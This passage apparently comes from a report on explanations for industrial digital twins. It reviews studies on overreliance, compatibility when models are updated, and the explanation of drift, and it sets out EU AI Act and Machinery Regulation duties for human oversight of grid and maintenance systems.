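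Acceptance rises by more than nine percentage points and the number of correct decisions also rises, but the team catches seven fewer errors. A company that judged the explanation only by acceptance or by correct decisions would call it a success. As with air traffic controllers, a higher acceptance rate does not show better oversight.

The explanation prevents 87 needless overrides but lets through seven more errors, so it saves money only if an uncaught error costs less than about 12 times as much as a needless override. If a needless override costs €100 for an extra inspection, the limit is roughly €1,200. A seized pump that stops a production line would probably cost far more. The radiologists made a better trade, since those with heatmaps found the same share of lesions as those without and raised fewer false alarms.

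### One worn bearing, two explanations

Maintenance staff often work from sensor readings, which have no spot for a heatmap to highlight. The University of Toronto's *Human-AI Interaction* programme has studied what could replace heatmaps for such data. In one of the programme's experiments, on machine learning for maintenance, Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson (2023) examined normative and contrastive explanations. A normative explanation shows what a typical case of the predicted class looks like, while a contrastive one compares that class with an alternative.

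Suppose a model reports that a pump bearing is worn. These are invented readings:

| | Vibration | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| This bearing | 4.6 mm/s | 68 °C |
| Typical worn bearing | 4.8 mm/s | 70 °C |
| Typical bearing short of grease | 4.5 mm/s | 88 °C |

A normative explanation would show the first two rows, and the technician could see that this bearing resembles other worn ones. A contrastive explanation would add the third row and show that the temperature is 20 degrees too low for a lack of grease. Vibration is about the same whether a bearing is worn or lacks grease, so the technician can't use it to tell the two apart.

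Suppose the model again reports wear, but the bearing is at 80 °C. With the normative explanation alone, the technician sees a good match on vibration and a somewhat hot bearing, and may order a replacement. The third row shows that the temperature is slightly closer to that of a bearing short of grease, which is a reason to try greasing the bearing first.

Either explanation could also mislead. A misaligned shaft might produce the same two readings as a worn bearing. The bearing would then look like a typical worn one, and ruling out a lack of grease would make that diagnosis seem even more certain. A contrastive explanation helps only if it names an alternative the technician ought to consider.

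Evidence from other fields suggests that it matters which alternative an explanation compares with the software's choice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that contrast the software's choice with the one a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 people, these improved participants' ability to decide without help more than one-sided explanations did, and decisions were no less accurate. Maintenance staff have to diagnose faults when the software fails, so that skill may matter as much as the immediate decision.

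However, participants in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, preferred contrastive explanations in some scenarios and full explanations in others. They did not rate the contrastive explanations as better in quality.

### A maintenance experiment that found no benefit

*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) reports an earlier experiment at Toronto in which 24 chemical-engineering students judged the condition of a valve, a pump and a cooler in a hydraulic system. Each component could be normal, slightly faulty or failed. A decision aid gave its own answer in all 48 trials, and eight of those answers were deliberately wrong.

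Each student worked with four displays in turn:

- the sensor graphs and a table of probabilities, with no explanation
- the same, with the weight the aid gave to each reading
- the same, with the if-then rules behind the answer
- the same, with both weights and rules

The weights are a form of feature attribution, like the Shapley values in the wastewater example. The researchers chose errors that such displays should expose. In four trials the aid relied on a reading that the imaginary company's rules did not allow, and in the other four it gave too much weight to a reading that the rules treated as unreliable.

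None of the explanations significantly affected how often students overruled the wrong answers or accepted the correct ones. Trust, workload and response time did not change significantly either.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each student saw only two wrong answers with each display, or 48 for the whole group. The estimate for feature weights is compatible with anything from a 40 per cent fall in the odds of catching an error to more than a threefold rise.

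The training may also have made the explanations largely unnecessary. Students had learned to read five sensor values, compare each with a threshold and average the resulting probabilities. Anyone who followed this procedure could compare their own answer with the aid's. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues suggest another reason, that they had simplified the model to five readings per component so that people could finish the task. Explanations might help more with the original model, which used 68.

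### Do explanations increase overreliance?

The strongest evidence that explanations can lead people to accept wrong predictions comes from earlier experiments in which people and software were about equally accurate. Deferring to the software does not by itself improve the results in such experiments, so a real gain in judgement should be easier to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) summarises these experiments as showing that explanations made people accept more predictions, whether correct or not, and that people did worse on the cases the software got wrong than if they had worked alone. A later review, *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, also cites evidence that explanations raise acceptance of advice whether or not it is correct.

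One proposed cause is that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust. Another is that people settle on the software's answer as soon as they see it and then find reasons to keep it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that overreliance depends partly on how much effort people choose to spend. A person can accept the output, redo the task or check the explanation. If checking the explanation takes as much work as redoing the task, people have no new reason to check. They argue that earlier experiments often had this flaw. In one, participants guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking it meant estimating every ingredient and adding up the results, which is no easier than judging the whole meal.

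To test this, they ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from simulated software. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder ones, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than checking the explanation, people with explanations accepted fewer of the software's wrong answers. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when people earned more for a correct answer.

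This account fits the other experiments reasonably well. Checking one marked spot on a circuit board is much quicker than searching the whole board. The Toronto students had to go through the sensor readings whether or not they saw the weights. With X-rays, the heatmap shortens the search, but deciding what the shadow is remains the hard part.

But a quick check covers only what the explanation shows. If the software misses a defect, the heatmap may have no useful mark, and the worker has to search the whole board as before. The Siemens workers with heatmaps caught nearly all of the software's errors, including the two defects it missed. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge, however, that 14 per cent of the images showed a defect or lesion, more than these experts would normally see. Workers who rarely see a defective board may search the unmarked ones less carefully.

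Designers can also force people to think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study found that such measures reduced overreliance, with people overriding more wrong predictions, but also led them to override more correct ones.

The most recent pooled evidence suggests that gains like those at Siemens are unusual. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Explanations added little to performance on average in comparisons with predictions alone, which covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation (feature attribution, similar examples or the change that would alter the output) made no significant difference by itself.

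An average over many tasks cannot show that explanations are useless for a particular one, and the maze experiments give reason to expect large differences between tasks. Haag's analysis also measures task performance, which can stay level while one override rate improves and the other gets worse. When a model is usually right, performance can even improve while people catch fewer errors, as in the X-ray study.

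### Forecasts of remaining life

Many maintenance twins forecast a part's remaining useful life, the time it can run before it needs repair or replacement. *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (Kobayashi and Alam, 2024) describes a design in which a filter uses sensor data to update the twin's estimate of the machine's current state, and a machine-learned model predicts how the wear will continue. Interpretation software then shows which factors drive the forecast. Andringa et al. (2025) apply counterfactual explanations to such forecasts. For a bearing with 20 weeks left, such an explanation might be that it would last 30 weeks if the pump ran at 90% of its current speed.

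The two override rates are harder to apply here, because a forecast of remaining life is nearly always wrong. If the twin predicts that a bearing will last 20 weeks and it fails after 18, the error is harmless if the team replaces the bearing in week 15 but serious if they wait until week 19. Researchers would have to define a wrong forecast by the decision it leads to, for instance one that would delay the replacement until after the failure.

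Unlike pulp-mill operators, maintenance staff who replace a bearing early can take the old one apart and measure the wear. If the twin predicted two more weeks of life and the bearing looks almost new, they have reason to doubt the next forecast. This evidence comes too late for the bearing they replaced, and they can discover that a forecast was too long only when a part fails in service.

Kobayashi and Alam did not test their explanations on maintenance staff. They write that user studies are still needed on how explanations affect operators' trust and actions, and that turning explanations into cost-effective maintenance advice needs further validation. Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025) found in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* that research on digital twins for making biological medicines similarly concentrates on the technology and often overlooks the operators, who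 still have to assess the situation when something goes wrong.

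## When the model updates itself: explaining what has changed

Staff who work with a model for months learn where it goes wrong. A technician may know that a twin's forecasts are reliable for worn bearings but not for new ones. An update can make that knowledge wrong even if it makes the model more accurate on average. It can also leave expert users unable to tell why the model now gives a different output for the same input, a problem Hatherley (2025) calls "update opacity" in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. Most explanations don't help, because they describe only the current version of the model.

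### A better model and a worse team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short version of their paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how such an update affects people's decisions. Online workers played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line, and a simulated AI called Marvin recommended labelling each object "defective" or "not defective". Workers who accepted the label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

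The game assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could learn to spot defects. Workers could only learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. At first, Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group, Marvin still made errors on the same kind of object. A second group had a compatible update, which confined the errors to part of the old category, such as small blue squares. A third group had an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

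Teams with the compatible update did better than teams with no update. Teams with the incompatible update did worse than teams that kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because the workers had to relearn when to trust the updated version.

An incompatible update could wipe out most of a worker's earnings. Suppose a worker accepts everything except blue squares and earns $3.20 per 100 objects. If all 15 of the updated Marvin's errors fall on objects the worker accepts, the worker gains 4 cents on 65 objects and loses 16 cents on 15, earning 20 cents in total. After the compatible update, a worker with the same habit still earns $3.20, and one who discovers that large blue squares are now safe to accept earns $3.40.

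The game was very different from a digital twin, and it made relearning easy because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule and workers saw the result of each decision at once. Pulp-mill operators wait hours for a result, so they would probably take much longer to discover a new weakness. But they know their plant and might spot some bad advice without having seen the model fail before.

### Measuring compatibility

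Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility score of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 88.

| | Old model right | Old model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model right | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| New model wrong | 10 | 2 | 12 |
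| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The score is 70/80 = 0.875. An operator who had learned exactly which 80 cases to trust would now accept ten wrong outputs, having accepted none before. They would also keep overruling the model on the 18 cases it now gets right, so at first they would gain nothing from the improvement.

Ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the versions on predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. Performance always improved, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A routine recalibration adds much less data, so it may disrupt less.

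Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train the model to minimise. Normally that is a loss L, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = L + λ × D

Here D equals L for cases the old model got right and zero for all others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, an error on a case the old model got right counts three times as much as any other error. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility at first with little loss of accuracy, but further gains required larger losses. In the example above, they might have to choose between a model that is right on 88 cases with a score of 0.875 and one that is right on 86 with a score of 0.975.

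Operators have learned to trust the model in different cases, so the same update can disrupt some operators more than others. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, and the gains vary widely among them.

A twin's developers also need to choose carefully which data they apply the penalty to. If a pump has worn, last year's readings may not reflect how it behaves now. A penalty for departing from the old model's correct answers on those readings would discourage the new model from learning about the wear.

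### Three reasons for a different answer

Suppose the twin of the cooling pump recommended 90 per cent speed yesterday and recommends 95 per cent today for the same cooling load. How the operator should respond depends on why the recommendation changed.

| Cause | Evidence | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The pump has worn | A portable gauge confirms the low pressure reading | Follow the advice, keep the update and plan a repair |
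| The pressure sensor has drifted | The portable gauge disagrees with the sensor | Mark the sensor as faulty, recalibrate it and undo model changes based on its readings |
| Software has retrained the model | The old and new versions give different answers for the same readings | Check the cases where they differ, then keep the new version, limit its use or restore the old one |

If the twin saves its earlier versions, it can measure how much of a change in its recommendation comes from retraining. Suppose the recommendation has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, and the old version, given today's readings, recommends 91 per cent. Then one point of the rise comes from the readings and four come from the new model. Each saved version has to include every adjusted parameter, such as the wear estimate, or the comparison will miss gradual recalibration.

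This comparison cannot show whether the readings changed because of the pump or the sensor. The operator needs a second instrument for that, and even a disagreement between the instruments has more than one possible cause. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) distinguishes sensor drift, in which the sensor changes, from environmental drift, in which something other than the measured quantity affects its readings. If heat from a nearby motor distorts the readings, a new sensor may have the same problem. The paper also proposes recalibrating each sensor at intervals that depend on how uncertain its readings have become.

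A change in the equipment that supplies a model's data can also lead to a change in the model itself. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, imagine a hospital system that recommends where to treat stroke patients. New firmware changes the images from the hospital's scanners, so the developer retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. A doctor who learns only that the model has changed would not know that the scanners prompted the change.

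### Can a twin check its own updates?

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, built a twin that tests each update before using it. The twin controls a simulated machine that builds metal parts layer by layer, while the properties of the metal gradually change. It works in three steps:

1. For each new measurement, the software calculates which way the model's parameters would have to move to reduce the error. If the model still fits, these directions largely cancel out. If they start to point the same way, the software concludes that the process has drifted.
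2. It trains a small set of added parameters on recent data and leaves the original network alone, so that the model does not forget what it learned earlier.
3. It compares the new version with the current one on the same data, and switches only if the new version's errors are lower by a statistically significant amount.

In the simulation, the updated twin predicted more accurately and broke fewer operating limits than the alternatives. It is a twin in the strict sense, but the machine is simulated and the study involved no operators.

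The last step guards against updates that make predictions worse on average, but the new model in the table above could pass because it is right more often overall. A model that has adapted to a faulty sensor, as in the warehouse, could also pass because it predicts the false readings better than the old model does. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, a review by members of the same group, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note a related weakness in the field: developers commonly judge a twin's fast approximate models by their offline accuracy rather than their effect on decisions.

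### Explaining drift

Drift can affect a model's inputs or the relationship it has learned. The inputs change if a hot summer makes the pump run faster than usual, and the relationship changes if the pump adds less pressure at the same speed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) simulates changes with different causes and finds that they leave different statistical traces. Some of these changes make a model less accurate without altering its inputs, so software that monitored only the inputs would miss them.

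Accuracy can stay steady even when something has changed, so *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), which uses fraud data, also tests directly whether the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers has shifted. Residual tests like those used in grid control rooms can also show that a model no longer fits, but not why.

Newer methods try to get closer to the cause of a change. In one test in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025), two groups of cases swapped labels. The first method, averaging the input values for each label, showed a change, but the result would have looked similar if the groups' input values had shifted instead. The second compared the old and new models and showed where they disagreed. Only the third identified the swap. It found which input changes would alter the model's output and tracked how those changes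 differed over time.

A worn pump and a drifting sensor can produce the same shift in the data, so an operator cannot diagnose the cause from the shift alone. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) proposes using causal models to explain drift in a way that people who oversee complex systems can act on. Such a model would need to include the sensors as possible causes.

### Explaining the difference between two versions

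*Delta-Audit* (2025) explains an update by subtracting the old model's feature attributions from the new model's. In the pump example, suppose both versions start from a baseline speed of 87 per cent and receive today's readings:

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling load | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Pressure | +1 | +5 | +4 |
| Recommended speed | 91% | 95% | +4 |

The operator learns that the new version responds more strongly to the pressure reading, which is a good reason to check that sensor. The table does not show whether the stronger response is correct.

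*ReasonX* (2026) can look for contrastive explanations that hold for two decision trees trained at different times. If both versions would leave the spare pump off whenever the water is below 50 °C, the operator can keep relying on that rule. *VERBA* (2025) has a language model describe in words how two models differ, including the input ranges where they disagree. An operator could easily use a statement such as "The versions differ only above 90 per cent speed", but ordinary software should check the range because language models readily make up figures.

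Hatherley warns that such explanations may only approximate what changed inside a complex model, and could make people too confident in the new version. He suggests that models people can read directly may often be better where mistakes have serious consequences.

### What people notice after an update

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides the best evidence on how to show people an update. In the experiment, 280 people trained a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. They trained it by correcting its moves, and the system then proposed an updated agent. One group received only a notice and got the update automatically. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. They saw the agents on the grid they had just given feedback on, a random grid, or a grid on which the two agents' scores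 differed most.

When an update made the agent worse across a range of grids, 72.7 per cent of choices were correct among people who saw the grid with the greatest difference, compared with only 42.0 per cent among people who saw the familiar grid. The second group therefore accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse. People's satisfaction with the displays did not differ significantly, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which display was better.

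A twin could use its simulator to find the situations in which two versions of its model differ most. Researchers who compared two game-playing agents could score both correctly because they had set the rules of the game. If the simulator misrepresents the plant, the twin might score the worse version higher, so operators should also see how both versions would have performed on recorded events.

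*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) studied updates that changed a model's explanations but not its recommendations. Participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would fail to repay loans. They noticed the new explanations, but there was no reliable evidence that the updates changed how often they followed the model's advice. In the loan task, where participants had some prior knowledge, their stated trust and satisfaction depended partly on whether the new explanations agreed with that knowledge. Operators might likewise prefer a version of a model because its reasons sound familiar, even if its advice is no better.

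None of these experiments tested plant operators who had used a model for months.

### What a change notice should contain

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that announcing every update would overwhelm people. They propose measuring several aspects of a system when it enters service and disclosing an update if the system has moved further from those first measurements than a set threshold. Suppose a twin's accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent, but the share of hours in which it recommends the spare pump rises from 10 to 16 per cent. The changes add up to 7 percentage points, so with a threshold of 5 operators would be notified, although accuracy has hardly changed.

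Measuring from a fixed starting point matters for a twin that recalibrates continually. Six updates of one point each in the same direction would together cross the threshold, but comparing each version only with the previous one would miss this. Once the total has crossed the threshold, though, every later update could trigger another notice. Comparing each version with the last one announced would avoid these repeated notices.

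For people who use the system directly, Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short message on the working screen that names the affected cases and links to a comparison. Managers and auditors would get fuller records. For the pump, the operator's notice might read:

- **Change:** Since 06:00, the twin recommends up to 5 points more speed when the cooling load is high.
- **Reason:** Pressure readings have fallen for three weeks, so the software retrained the model.
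- **Cause:** Probably wear. Nobody has yet checked the pressure sensor against another gauge.
- **Performance:** Forecasts are better in steady running but worse during start-up.
- **Action:** Check the sensor this shift. The previous version is available until Friday.

The line about start-up shows operators where they can no longer trust the model as they did before, which a single accuracy figure would not show. The line about the cause separates what the software has inferred from what somebody has confirmed. Ferrario and Hatherley also want a record that the people concerned have received and acknowledged the notice. That record would not prove that people understood the notice, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave tests of different notices to future work.

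### Frequent small updates or rare announced ones

Frequent updates keep the model closer to the plant, but Chen and colleagues warn that updating a large neural network at every step takes a lot of computing power and can fit it to noise. Hatherley adds that writing a notice for each update becomes impractical if updates come every other day. Rare updates give people time to learn each version, but the model becomes increasingly outdated between them.

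A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Let R be the loss while operators get used to an update, T the number of days between updates, and g the amount by which an outdated model's daily loss grows each day. The average daily loss is

R/T + gT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2R/g). If R = 100 and g = 2, the best interval is ten days. If better notices or more compatible updates halve R, it falls to about seven. The formula treats every update as equally disruptive, but a small, compatible one may cost operators almost nothing. It also assumes that they finish adjusting before the next update arrives.

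A twin can use different schedules for different kinds of change. It can update its estimate of the current flow continuously, since operators expect it to change. It can adjust wear parameters within set limits, log each adjustment, and notify operators when the total change becomes large. Retraining can wait for a planned time, such as a shift handover, when operators can compare the old and new versions and approve the new one. European law has requirements for machinery whose behaviour evolves in use.

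Waiting to update the model is safe only if the old version remains good enough in the meantime. If a pump suddenly loses a third of its pressure, the operator may need to take manual control at once, or let the twin use a new version within tight speed limits until somebody checks the sensor.

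## European law: what the person in charge must be able to understand and stop

From December 2027, companies in the European Union that use certain AI systems will have to put people in charge who can understand, overrule and stop the system. Whether this duty covers a digital twin depends mainly on what the twin is for.

Suppose a data-driven twin of a high-voltage grid forecasts at 17:00 that line A will carry 104 per cent of its limit at 18:00 if line B fails. It recommends moving line C to a different connection inside a substation, which should reduce that load to 92 per cent. An operator can approve the recommendation and do the switching, or refuse.

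### When a grid twin counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or, as in the original Act, if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance or adds convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

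The grid twin could meet this definition either way. Its purpose is to keep a line from overloading, and an operator who followed bad advice from it could cause an overload.

The European Commission (2026) has drafted guidelines on where the boundary lies, though they do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out three conditions from the draft, all of which must hold:

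- The provider intends the system as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- The system helps to manage or operate one of the listed services, such as the electricity supply.
- The company that uses it is a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive.

The same software could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. The supplier may not know which case applies, because a company need not disclose its status and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in the purchase contract.

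The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. The page classes software as not high-risk if it warns the control room of a likely outage and leaves operators to switch loads, or if it finds anomalies for an operator to check. These examples are hard to reconcile because operators check anomalies to make decisions about load and stability. None of the examples is a twin that recommends switching.

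The Commission leaves out the warning system on the grounds that it is only one precaution among several and that a false warning does not create an outage. But a missing warning can help an outage spread, as in Ohio in 2003, when operators took a screen without alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.

A twin sold to keep lines within their limits after a failure is probably high-risk. Software also qualifies, whatever its stated purpose, if its malfunction would endanger health and safety. The supplier of such a twin could not avoid the classification by describing the same calculations as a way to cut the cost of congestion and arguing that they only optimise performance. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification. An assistant that waits for an operator's approval, like the one for the Greek grid,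 could therefore still be high-risk.

### Five things the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight. Its fourth paragraph requires the provider, usually the supplier, to deliver a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers do five things.

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | What would help the grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Residuals, a list of places without meters, and a warning when conditions fall outside the model's data |
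| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Examples of its past errors, and practice with wrong advice |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | What "92 per cent" refers to, and how uncertain it is |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Forecasts for refusing the advice and for other actions |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | What will keep running after the stop, and in what condition |

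For item (a), operators need both training and a live display. Training can cover the parts of the grid where the twin has few meters, but only a live display can show that the twin stopped fitting the readings at 16:40. An explanation of the recommendation would not replace either, because it describes how the model produced the recommendation, not how well the model matches the grid.

Item (b) calls for the least explanation of individual outputs. Knowing that people tend to over-rely on software does not stop them from doing it, and some explanations make it worse, as the radiologists' heatmaps may have done. Simulator sessions with deliberately wrong recommendations would give operators a more realistic idea of how often they accept bad advice.

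Only item (c) mentions interpretation tools, and it does not prescribe a method. For the grid twin, a plain statement may be enough: "Line A reaches 92 per cent at 18:00 if line B fails, with a likely range of 88 to 96." If the range were 80 to 104, the operator would have good reason to look for a safer plan. A contrastive explanation could add why the twin proposes moving line C instead of reducing output at a power station.

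The power to refuse under item (d) is of little use if the operator doesn't know what refusal leads to. In this example, refusing leaves line A at 104 per cent if line B fails, so a what-if forecast should cover refusal as well as the alternatives. The operator also needs a new forecast before reversing an action. If the operator moves line C at 17:15 and wants to move it back at 19:00, demand will have changed, and the old layout may no longer be safe.

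A stop button, item (e), is simple for a machine that is safe when stopped. Stopping an advisory twin only removes the advice, and power keeps flowing. If the twin does the switching itself, stopping it after the third of five steps could leave the grid in a layout nobody has checked. The designers would need to decide beforehand whether a stop completes, undoes or freezes the sequence, and the operator needs to know which.

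None of the five items mentions time. However, Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so a regulator could argue that an explanation nobody can read before the deadline doesn't meet this requirement. The provider's duty is to enable the overseer "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can comply even if a particular operator misses an error.

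### Instructions for use and competent overseers

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures, including any that help people interpret the output. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe how the system can explain its output. For a twin that updates itself, the most useful item may be a description of the changes the provider planned in advance, such as monthly retraining within set limits.

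These instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A grid company could receive an accurate manual and file it where no operator sees it. A limit that matters during a shift, such as poor forecasts in icy weather, needs to appear on the operator's screen when ice is likely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the instructions, suspend use if the system may present a serious enough risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These logs could later help operators trace a bad recommendation to a faulty reading. A grid company that develops its own twin is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

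If the twin is not high-risk, far fewer requirements apply. Article 4 still requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff. The Omnibus weakened this article, which used to require them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

Together, these articles require that overseers be able to interpret the system, but they do not give the operator a right to reasons for each recommendation. A provider might comply by supplying a well-designed live display and good training, and by offering detailed explanations only for later review.

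### Why Article 86 does not help

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. They can ask the deployer what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the article expressly excludes critical infrastructure. If an operator follows the twin's advice to cut off a district and a household there loses its heating, Article 86 therefore gives that household no right to an explanation, even if the twin is high-risk.

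An explanation under Article 86 would also be of little use to an operator, because it comes after the decision and is meant to let somebody outside the organisation understand or contest the result. The operator needs to know before switching whether the twin's map of the grid is correct.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The Parliament and Council did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86.

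| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices; new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if they were already in use |

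A twin already in service before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless it is for a public authority or its design changes significantly after that date. This gives companies a reason to install twins early and then leave their design alone. It is unclear how much retraining would bring an older twin under the Act. In the original Act, a significant change is much the same as a "substantial modification", which excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first conformity assessment. An older twin will never have had that assessment.

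Companies also lack a finished standard for human oversight. If a system meets a harmonised European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

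The standard on human oversight will be EN 18229-3. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body released the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies in charge, decided that a delayed AI standard can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. In that case, the comments go into the next version, so a gap that a control-room engineer spotted in the draft might not be closed until the second edition.

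The standard is unlikely to specify how much time a grid operator should get to read an explanation. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as covering terms, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, and it is not specific to any sector. Grid companies will probably have to work out the time limits themselves.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

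The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is more relevant to the warehouse, where a twin changes the rules that robots follow, than to the grid, because it will not normally cover software that advises people on switching. It applies to new machinery from 20 January 2027 and has specific requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", whose behaviour can change after sale.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is intended to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must allow the recording of data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning to evolve.

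Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. This requirement comes closer to a duty to explain than anything in Article 14. For example, a robot that is about to leave its usual aisle might have to announce the detour and the reason for it. But the stated reason can accurately describe a mistaken calculation, as with the fast clock in aisle 4.

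Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply without an equivalent of the full list in Article 14 of the AI Act.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

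A company could comply with every article and still have an operator who cannot prevent an accident. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only under four conditions:

- **Power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
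- **Knowledge:** the overseer has access to the relevant facts about the situation.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can act on their own judgement, and is not, for instance, too exhausted to do so.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do what the role is for.

An explanation contributes mainly to knowledge. Article 14 covers knowledge and power in some detail, and Article 26 adds competence and authority, but both largely leave out fatigue and motives. In Sterz and colleagues' account, power, knowledge and self-control also make overseers morally responsible for the outcome. If a company gives an operator 30 seconds to approve a plan that takes ten minutes to check, it would be unfair to blame the operator for the result.

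Ben Green (2022) doubts that such conditions hold often enough to build law on. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policies and argued that they assume an ability people mostly lack. Experiments suggest that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that explanations do not reliably help. Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and by letting its vendor and owner shift the blame to the person who approved its output.

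Both objections apply to the grid twin. If bad switching blacks out a city, the supplier can point to the operator's approval. Article 14 does not require the supplier to show in a trial that operators can catch the twin's errors, although the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures.

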